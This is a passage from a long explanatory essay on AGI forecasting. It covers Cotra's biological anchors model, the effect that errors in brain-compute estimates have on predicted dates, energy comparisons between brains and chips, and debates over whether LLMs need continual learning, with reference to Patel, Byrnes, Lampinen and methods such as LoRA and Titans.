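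The compute needed for training depends heavily on the horizon, which is how long it takes to find out whether the model did well. A model that writes grammatical English can be given feedback on every word, but for a model that runs a company, feedback on a strategy might take years. A reader's comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a later post by Cotra, gives her median data requirement as 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of one minute, training would then take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 60 seconds × 2.2 × 10¹³ data points, or about 10³¹ FLOP. With a horizon of one year, it would take about 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra's own medians ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

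She gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The resulting median was about 2050.

In 2022, Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training with short horizons, and seen AI improve faster than she expected. Her estimate of the brain's computing power was not among the main reasons for the change.

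### What an error about the brain does to the date

Suppose Carlsmith's central figure is 1,000 times too low, and the amount of computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. The delay is the number of years it takes to grow by a factor of 1,000:

log 1,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 4.3 years

The highest estimate drawn from the dendrite experiments is that the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times the central figure. Even that would delay the lifetime anchor's date by only about 8.6 years, provided that compute keeps growing at the assumed rate.

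The same mistake causes a longer delay under Cotra's neural network anchors, because she assumed that a model doing more computation would also have more parameters and so need more data. She assumed the data needed grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. With 1,000 times the computation per second and 1,000 times the parameters, training takes about 250,000 times as much computation, and the delay is 7.7 years.

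These delays are short only because growth is fast, and much of that growth has come from companies spending more. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasting-tournament participants, cites an Epoch AI finding that computation per dollar on the best chips grows tenfold every decade. If spending levelled off and only chips improved, a thousandfold error about the brain would mean a delay of 30 years. Someone who argues that AGI is far because neurons are much more complicated than Carlsmith allowed therefore also needs a reason to expect growth to slow.

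### Passing the lifetime anchor

Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but developers have long since passed 10²⁴. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 blog post, includes estimates for later models that its author got from the AI model Claude, which attributed them to Epoch AI. The estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, about 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. On these figures, GPT-4 used about 20 times the computation of a human upbringing, and GPT-4.5 more than 100 times. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more.

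Cotra did not expect AGI at 10²⁴, however. She multiplied the lifetime figure by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for human designs being less efficient than biological ones, which brings it to around 10²⁷. A training run ten times the size of GPT-4.5's would reach that level, and at fivefold annual growth that takes about 17 months. Developers may have reached it already, and they have certainly passed the unadjusted figure for the computation a brain performs while growing up.

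Byrnes offered a possible explanation in 2021, before this happened. He asked what would follow if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from today's neural networks, that people can understand, and that nobody has yet found. He did not fully endorse these assumptions. If they are correct, 10²⁴ FLOP produced a chatbot rather than human-level intelligence because the developers were running the wrong algorithm.

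Cotra gave the lifetime anchor so little weight because it conflicted with experimental evidence about how much training neural networks need, and because it implied that someone could have trained a transformative system years earlier. Byrnes replied that neither reason applies to an unknown algorithm, since nobody can run an algorithm before discovering it, and it might need a different amount of data than present networks do.

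He also thought her allowance for inefficiency should have lowered the estimate, not raised it. Carlsmith's figure already describes the computation needed to imitate the brain on a computer, so multiplying it by 1,000 counts the inefficiency of computers twice. Imitation also wastes computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Programmers who understood the brain's algorithm would write it directly, so Byrnes expected it to need less computation than Carlsmith's figure suggests.

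The date then depends on when someone finds the algorithm. Byrnes thought it plausible, by which he meant a chance of more than one in four, that large-scale systems would follow within ten years and that training one would cost less than $10 million. He based this partly on the seven years between AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, and the language model GPT-2. A new algorithm could also reuse much of the hardware, money and expertise that has accumulated since. He guessed that the engineering would take three to six years. Training might take up to five more years, depending on whether many copies of a system can learn different things at once and then pool what they have learned. If they can't, a single system has to go through all of its training in sequence, even if its developers have more chips.

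Others think computing power was never the right measure, because nothing in particular happened when training runs passed the anchor. Nobody can say exactly when they passed it. A commenter under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure. That puts an upbringing at 10²³ FLOP, which GPT-3 had already passed in 2020. The same commenter thought GPT-3 matched at most 10% of a brain, mainly the parts for language. Unlike children, systems trained with 100 times the computation of an upbringing still don't keep learning after their release.

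Computing power does matter, since language models have improved steadily as developers have used more of it. But this shows only that more computation makes a network better than a smaller network of the same kind. A network with as much computation as a brain may not be as good as a brain, because the two may learn very different amounts from each operation.

Under both readings, pessimists can't argue that the hardware for AGI is decades away unless the brain needs something like 10²¹ FLOP/s. In that case, a brain would perform about 10³⁰ FLOP during an upbringing, and no developer is close to using that much computation. Byrnes's reading alone isn't a reason to expect AGI soon, because no one knows when someone will discover the missing algorithm. But once someone does, AGI may arrive with little warning.

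### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast's record

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. Cotra allowed for future systems that do the same thing with less computation, but a commenter at Astral Codex Ten recalls Yudkowsky expecting "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". Another commenter there stresses his historical argument that people have tried many biological reference points over the years and tend to predict AGI about 30 years after the date of writing. If so, the date probably depends on what sounds reasonable to the forecaster.

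Cotra argued in her report that her estimate was useful even if AI took another path, because by the time the path she described became affordable, someone would have taken it or found a cheaper one. But this reasoning makes her date roughly a latest date, if her path works at all, and Yudkowsky complained that she had used it as a central estimate. He thought that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would find a better method first.

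In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He finds that she was right about much that her critics doubted. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later put the improvement at 200%, a tripling. She also underestimated computing power, though by less. As a result, she forecast that "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

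The 30% came mostly from one study, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at classifying images fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. But progress turned out to be faster on hard tasks, where researchers hadn't yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

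Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and Cotra's target at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². Closing it would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the error adds about ten years. John Croxton, whose 2025 analysis Alexander draws on, put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

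Alexander takes this as a partial vindication. He points out that the strangest anchors, at the top and bottom of the range, roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or so, because five such errors usually multiply to less than a factor of five, but that averaging can't rescue inputs that have nothing to do with the answer. For example, more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor is done by nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AGI.

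The post also claims that Yudkowsky's different approach has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses computing power after training instead of during it. By the estimates above, GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier numbered version took about 100 times as much as the one before it. Alexander thinks the change is too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the post partly agrees with him, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

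Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* credits David Schneider-Joseph with another objection, this one to how Cotra compared AI with the brain. She estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times worse than the brain's. According to Schneider-Joseph's comment at Astral Codex Ten, she based this partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. His objection is that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvement in algorithms between those years. Alexander replied that she had also considered how impressive animals with different numbers of neurons are, which at least has something to do with intelligence.

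Some readers suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's result, and that if she had assumed faster algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to reach a respectable date. Alexander looked into this and became less convinced, because hers was almost the only study of the subject at the time. One reader replied that Cotra had found several other ways to shorten the timeline in her 2022 revision, so she must have had room to choose.

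Yudkowsky was closer on the date, at least judging by the forecasts that Alexander considers current, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It is harder to say that he was right about the method, since the same model gives 2030 with better inputs. The correction that mattered was to the estimated growth of computing and algorithms, not to the neuroscience. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate moves the date by about three years. The biology in the model therefore affects the date surprisingly little, and a forecaster who knew only the growth rates and made a very rough guess at the compute required would have done nearly as well.

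### The energy gap

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years that comes to:

20 W × 24 hours × 365.25 days × 30 years ≈ 5.3 MWh

*NeuroAI and Beyond* cites 50 GWh for training one large AI model, about 9,500 times as much. The ratio seems to support Zador and colleagues, who include energy use in their list of gaps.

However, developers can copy a trained model, while each person has to be educated separately. If 100 million people use the model, its training took 0.5 kWh per user, roughly what a brain uses in a day. If the model did the work of 9,500 trained adults, its training would have used no more energy than their brains used while they were growing up.

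Running the model uses energy too. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at its peak on 250 watts, so two of them reach Carlsmith's central figure on 500 watts, 25 times what a brain needs. The gap is much smaller if one counts the energy a person's whole body uses, including outside working hours. A person on 2,000 kilocalories a day uses nearly 100 watts around the clock but works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, which comes to over 400 watt-hours for each hour of work, compared with 500 for the two chips. This comparison understates the energy the chips would need, because they rarely reach their peak and also need cooling and memory, but it suggests that the difference in running energy is too small to prevent AGI from being used.

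Energy costs little compared with everything else in AI. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 50 GWh costs $5 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips. Energy use also doesn't directly limit what a model can do, since the model would give the same answers if it used half the electricity.

The more serious limit is on how fast training runs can grow. A run that uses 50 GWh over 100 days needs a steady supply of about 21 megawatts. If training runs grew fivefold a year and chips became no more efficient, a 100-day run three years later would need about 2,600 megawatts, as much as two or three large nuclear reactors produce. Developers couldn't get that much power quickly even with enough money, because power stations and grid connections take years to build.

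In a 2026 comment on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, a reader doubted that computing power could keep growing 3.6-fold a year. The reader wrote that residents were already resisting new data centres and blaming them for higher electricity bills and strain on local grids. The reader assumed that this growth meant more than three times as many data centres each year, which overstates the problem because the figure also includes cheaper computation and longer training runs. Still, electricity demand would rise steeply without very large efficiency gains.

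Energy limits could help the pessimists' case. If an electricity shortage nearly stopped the growth of computing power, a large error about the brain would again delay AGI by decades instead of a few years. Alexander expected a collapse in investment to cause a delay of only a year or two, because the richest companies would buy their rivals' data centres and carry on. A reader objected that without new chip factories, the amount of computing power added each year would stop growing. An electricity shortage would have a similar effect, and cheap second-hand data centres wouldn't help, since they need electricity too.

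Neuromorphic chips, which copy features of nervous systems in hardware, might ease the shortage. Many designs save the energy of moving data to and from memory by storing the weights where the computation happens, as synapses do, and their units use little power when they have no signal to send. Physical limits would allow much more efficient hardware. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, millions of times his central figure for the brain.

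There is little evidence that such chips will matter soon. The savings that Islam and colleagues reported for dendrite-like transistors came from simulated hardware and small networks. The models in the training estimates above all ran on conventional chips, and developers would have to rebuild much of their software to switch. That might take about as long as the three to six years Byrnes guesses for engineering a new algorithm. But AGI doesn't depend on the switch unless conventional chips run short of power first, or the definition of AGI requires a machine that carries its own power supply. Supplying 500 watts for computation from a robot's battery would be difficult, although a data centre could do most of the computation.

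## Learning after training and long-term memory

A new employee usually gets better at a job for months or years, but a language model's weights stay the same the whole time it does the job. Continual learning is lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended, without losing earlier knowledge. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Andrew Lampinen, 2026) describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the largest gaps between humans and AI. Animals from invertebrates to humans learn throughout their lives, according to a review of the biology (Kudithipudi, 2022), so this ability doesn't require a large brain.

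### Two memory systems in the brain

An influential account of how brains manage this is complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. It divides the work between the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in each side of the brain, and the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. A memory passes through three stages:

1. The hippocampus stores the experience quickly, often after a single exposure. Only a small share of its neurons take part in any one memory, so two memories have few neurons in common and a new one does little damage to the old.
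2. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays what it has stored. Neuroscientists have recorded this in rats. Cells that fired one after another while the animal ran along a track fire again in the same order, and much faster, while it sleeps.
3. Each replay changes the connections in the cortex slightly. Because the replays come mixed with other experiences, the cortex gradually learns what they have in common and keeps what it already knew.

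It helps that the third stage is slow. The cortex uses many of the same connections for all birds, so if it made one large change when a child learned that penguins are birds that can't fly, the child might wrongly conclude that robins can't fly either.

Some of the evidence comes from patients such as Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many memories from long before the operation, as one would expect if they had already reached the cortex. He could also improve at some manual skills with practice, so some kinds of learning don't depend on the hippocampus. The division into a fast system and a slow one is a simplification, because, as Lampinen adds, the brain's learning systems overlap in time. Synapses change over anything from milliseconds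 to a lifetime, and memory for events is already at work within a minute.

### How a network forgets

Artificial networks in this scheme resemble a cortex without a hippocampus, so they have the problem the theory predicts. Caltech's *New Algorithm Enables Neural Networks to Learn Continuously* gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits and is then trained on another task. It may learn the new task but lose its ability to recognise digits. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

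A unit with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at zero. The first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that answer, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ alone. The unit now gives 0.5 on the first task, where it used to give 1.

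The unit could have solved both tasks with weights of 0 and 1. Training missed this solution because it adjusted the weights for one task at a time. If training alternates between the tasks, the error on the first one halves every round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and the weights approach 0 and 1. Replay helps the cortex in the same way, by mixing old memories with new ones. The problem also wouldn't have occurred if the tasks had used different inputs, and so different weights, much as the hippocampus gives each memory mostly its own neurons.

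Engineers have borrowed the idea of replay, most successfully in game-playing systems. But their versions generally store the actual experiences. Lampinen says this came to look impractical as tasks grew more numerous and complex. Other methods protect each weight according to how much it mattered for earlier tasks, or direct each change towards weights where it will do the least harm.

It is less clear how badly today's LLMs forget. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, says forgetting is as inevitable in modern LLMs as in the small networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. Lampinen reports the opposite trend. In wider networks, the changes needed to learn different tasks overlap less, so learning one task does less damage to the others. Pre-training also reduces forgetting, and the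 benefit grows with network size. Even when a network's performance on an old task collapses, its inner layers often still hold the relevant information, and developers can recover the skill fairly easily by retraining the output layers.

Lampinen's best evidence is that developers already train LLMs in several stages, on very different data and with different kinds of reward. This would fail if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. It is good evidence that forgetting is manageable when experts choose the data and check the results, but weaker evidence about a model that would have to update itself thousands of times on whatever its users gave it.

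A network can also lose plasticity, meaning earlier training makes it worse at learning anything new. Standard techniques reduce this problem too, such as rescaling the signals in each layer and pulling the weights gently towards zero during training.

Lampinen thinks the larger remaining weakness is that LLMs don't build on what they have learned as people do. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. LLMs have learned an enormous number of tasks, but they can't learn an entirely new field as efficiently and reliably as one would hope from all that experience. Preventing forgetting wouldn't be enough to change this.

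### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Developers don't let a model learn from its users, and forgetting is only one reason. According to Transformer, malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose some of its original training over time. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually looking up notes in a separate database. Transformer compares the chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

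Safety testing is another reason. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. A model that keeps learning after its release is no longer quite the one its developers tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that all the earlier safety tests might then be invalid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI safe.

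Separate weights for each user would also be expensive. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce text. If many users share weights, one read serves them all. In August 2026 Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that running a private version of a model for one person might use the hardware less than a hundredth as efficiently as usual. A large company could spread the cost of its own version over many employees and agents.

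AI products' lack of continual learning is poor evidence of how hard the problem is, because developers might keep the weights fixed for safety or cost even if they knew how to update them without making the model forget what it had learned. The same concerns also weaken the optimists' case, since a method that works in the laboratory could still be too risky or expensive to use.

### Students who never practise

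Patel made the best-known case that this gap will delay AGI. He had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to help produce his podcast, for example to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he scored the models at five out of ten on such tasks. The tasks are short and involve only text, so they should have suited the models well. He was bothered that the score didn't improve. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and becomes much better over six months, whereas with the models Patel could only reword his instructions.

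He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched the instrument. Students won't learn to play this way even with better notes, because much of the skill comes from blowing, listening and adjusting.

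Patel grants that models learn something within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay he was drafting with an LLM, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Automatic summaries helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

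He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He is pessimistic only about the next few years, and he gave an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. He thinks a model that could learn this way might quickly become superintelligent without further improvements to its algorithms, because copies of it could pool what they learned in different jobs.

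In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that he thought LLMs lacked counterparts to some parts of the brain. He likened the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to cortical tissue, and the models' written reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex. But he saw nothing equivalent to the hippocampus, or to older structures such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. He suggested that the context window is like what a person takes in during a day. When the person sleeps, the brain distils some of this into its lasting connections, but LLMs have no such stage.

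Karpathy cares about continual learning because he judges AI agents by comparing them to human workers. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes him as saying that we should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern" and ask when we would prefer it to a person. An intern who forgot everything overnight would be hard to employ. Still, Karpathy called the remaining problems difficult but tractable, and Transformer reports his view that continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away.

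Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made a more fundamental objection to Patel the month before. Animals act, see what happens and adjust throughout their lives, with no separate training phase. An LLM learns to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen in the world. Sutton argued that without a goal, a model has no standard for judging whether what it said was right, so it has nothing to learn from while people use it. In his view, LLMs are therefore a poor foundation for continual learning, and researchers should start from systems that learn from experience.

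Sutton's criticism fits pre-training better than the later stages. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so models do learn from whether their own attempts succeed. But that learning stops at release, and the developers choose the problems. In December 2025, Patel used these limits to argue against short timelines. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use web browsers or Excel. He reasoned that this work would soon be pointless if a model that could teach itself on the job were close.

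But companies may sensibly pay for skills they can sell now, even if they expect a better method in two years. Their spending shows that they didn't yet have that method, but it is weaker evidence of when they expected to find it.

Whether AGI needs continual learning also depends on how one defines AGI. Turing Post quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, as saying that a human being is not an AGI in the sense that pre-training suggests, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. AGI requires continual learning by definition if general intelligence means the ability to learn any job. But if AGI only has to do the work, a model that already knows most jobs after training might qualify.

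### Can a fixed network imitate a learner?

In 2026 Byrnes argued that training an LLM to imitate people won't give it their ability to learn continually, however large the LLM is. He uses "continual learning" to mean the kind of learning that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does over a million games against itself, or that a person does over twenty years in a profession. The learner acquires new concepts, builds others on top of them, and can discover things that nobody has shown it.

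Byrnes asks us to imagine a network that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It starts by playing at random and improves over a million steps. Developers train a transformer to predict each move in the whole process, then freeze its weights. The transformer may become good at imitating the network's play at any stage of that process. Byrnes doubts that it could keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played better than anything in its training data.

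Byrnes reasons that an ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the player's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can only find the setting of its own weights that comes closest. Those weights are then fixed, and they have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. He argues that the only practical way to find out where those changes lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running its own learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

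Byrnes applies this to LLMs with another thought experiment. Suppose developers remove all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on the subject into its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, for example, one first has to understand matrix multiplication. A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many concepts it can work out in succession before it has to produce the next word. A student overcomes this limit by studying for weeks, while her brain changes. By the end, she immediately understands sentences that used to be gibberish to her.

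One reader replied that reasoning models no longer face the limit on layers, because they write down intermediate conclusions and read them again, which feeds the last layer's results back to the first. A model might write itself an unusually clear explanation of a matrix and use it to understand the next idea. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook for the model to read, and that it has to process all of them again with the same weights each time it produces a word. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought reinforcement learning could teach them to write notes that suit their own early layers.

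The reader seems right that no simple proof of impossibility works if a model can write things down. Mathematicians often replace a long argument with a short statement that is easy to reuse, and a model could do the same. But learning a whole field from its notes would take much more than that. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, although a developer could do so by training a model on carefully filtered data.

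Some experiments address the narrower question of whether a network can learn to learn by imitation. One reader pointed to a system trained on another agent's learning history that, according to a graph, outperformed that agent. Byrnes objected that the system had probably seen the agent's later and better attempts, which the graph left out. If so, it had learned how to play the game and not how to learn. The reader rechecked the graph and conceded that he had misread it.

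Another reader trained a small network to imitate a simple method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training covered 50 steps, and it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This supports the principle, but the task only requires tracking how often each machine has paid out, and imitating someone learning linear algebra would require tracking vastly more.

A stronger objection to Byrnes is that AGI research may not require much new learning. Models already learn computer science, statistics and machine learning in training, and one reader suggested that much progress in AI is possible without new concepts as deep as those of linear algebra. Byrnes partly agrees about ordinary programming. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do many tasks that take a professional eight hours. Models' success at such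 tasks is therefore weak evidence that they can learn continually, but it also shows how much they can do without continual learning.

If Byrnes is right, a frozen network can't substitute for continual learning, however much text it is given to read. He expects that someone will eventually write a learning algorithm that changes the weights directly, but his argument doesn't establish whether that will take two years or twenty.

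### Longer contexts and better notes

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that existing methods might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Pre-training and reinforcement learning already give a model far broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning partly substitutes for learning on the job, though Amodei called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He was confident that these methods would get most of the way to that goal but less sure that they would reach it.

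Amodei's main example was programming. New engineers may need six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company, and that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves.

Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code is a written memory of the project, while a video editor's knowledge of what an audience likes isn't in any file. He also cited a study from the year before in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. That study tested older tools, and Amodei insisted that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Patel's first point is harder to answer. Amodei suggested that a model could read the editor's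 past work and viewers' comments and ask the staff questions, but that would help only as far as the knowledge can be put into words.

At 250 words a minute, a person takes about 67 hours, or just over eight working days, to read a million words. Six months of work is roughly 1,000 hours, enough to read 15 million words at that rate. A context would have to hold about 20 million tokens to fit that much text, which is within the range of 10 to 100 million that Patel mentioned. The longest context windows Transformer describes hold one to two million tokens.

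How soon models get there depends on which trend one projects. Patel noted that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo between 2020 and 2023, which is a factor of four each year, and thought they had grown little since. At that rate, going from one million to 20 million takes just over two years:

log 20 ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.2 years

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates the growth at 30-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to under eleven months. If Patel is right that growth has nearly stalled, neither figure helps much in predicting the wait.

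A longer context alone isn't enough, because people report that models get worse at using a context as it fills up. Amodei attributes this partly to developers training models on short contexts and then offering longer ones. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem. The model has to store numbers for every token it has read, which takes up a lot of memory on the chips. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts could be slow and expensive without much better hardware and algorithms.

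A model doesn't have to keep everything in its context if it can write notes and look things up later. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel that continual learning is a distraction for researchers, "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe". He thinks developers only have to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar argument using the familiar comparison to aeroplanes.

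Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that Patel's examples require a new learning method. If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, he could save some and provide them at the start of every session. A programmer could stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement by explaining it in a code comment, as people do for their colleagues. Mowshowitz also points out that companies spend years training some employees, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into a single AI tool.

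These remedies suit preferences and facts better than skills. Mowshowitz says he could eventually write a program that would let a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That would answer Patel if a model could write such a program itself whenever it needed a new skill, but in this example Mowshowitz does much of the learning.

Notes can also do harm if a model uses them badly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that models used to bring up stored memories where they didn't belong, and that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still did. When its context began with an irrelevant note about an apple, Kimi always mentioned the apple, whereas Claude ignored the note. The post predicts that memory will keep improving as models become more capable, especially if developers train them to use it.

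Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that learning on the job isn't what holds models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they did worse at programming than people given three hours, which is too short for on-the-job learning to explain much of the difference. He thought the models were confused too often or bad at working independently. Models have since improved a great deal at longer tasks even though their weights stayed fixed after release, which supports his view. But as the other weaknesses disappear, their inability to learn on the job may become the main obstacle.

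A good test would measure whether a system gets better with practice. Parth Asawa, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has built one called Continual Learning Bench. Asawa explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary benchmarks consist of independent tasks, so they can't show whether an agent learned anything from earlier ones. In his test, an agent repeatedly queries an unfamiliar database and has to adapt when the database's structure changes. Agents fail mainly because they manage their notes badly or don't adjust. If agents with fixed weights came to match people on tests like this over hundreds of hours of varied work, Patel's argument would be much weaker.

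### Updating the weights after release

Other researchers are trying to change the weights themselves. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is small. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the original table has about 16.8 million weights and the addition has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The original knowledge stays in *W*, and a developer can restore the old model by removing the addition. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook. They are fine for changing a recipe, but it would take an unwieldy number to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

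Training such an addition still takes time. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces the additional weights. This comes close to the night's sleep that Karpathy says models lack, since information moves from the context into the weights and the model no longer needs the document in its context. Context distillation has the same aim but uses ordinary training, in which the model learns to answer without the document as it would have answered with it. Lampinen considers this an effective way to move skills into the weights, though he notes that developers can't do it for every context. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as continual learning in his sense, because putting a document into the weights doesn't enable the model to develop new concepts and build on them.

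Google's Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger model. The main model's weights stay fixed, but the module updates its own weights whenever its predictions are badly wrong. Brains also remember surprising events better than routine ones.

Google followed this with Nested Learning in November 2025, which arranges a network's weights in levels that change at different speeds. Fast weights adjust immediately to new information, while slow weights retain older knowledge. The researchers drew on brain waves, which coordinate distant regions at several frequencies, but their design also resembles the brain's combination of a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning cortex. Hope, a model built on this principle, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks.

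The result is promising but so far provides little evidence about AGI. Hope had 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, depending on the version. Transformer cites an estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a trillion, which would make it at least 750 times larger. Methods that work in small networks often fail to help in large ones. The tests also measured how well Hope retained information, not whether it could acquire new skills in realistic conditions. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his method would be enough for continual learning.

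Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was blunter, telling Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". A system that learned like a person would have to collect its own training data from experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and store what it learned without overwriting old memories. Liu said nobody had demonstrated this. He also warned that when several learning systems operate side by side, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

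Some groups have begun to work on Liu's first requirement. Researchers at MIT developed SEAL, a method in which a model produces the data for its own further training. The start-up Engram is trying to train a model's weights on what its users want it to remember. Its co-founder Jessy Lin expected such training to work together with notes and search tools, in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the site of Engram's investor Sequoia Capital. This combination would hardly be surprising, since the brain also combines methods.

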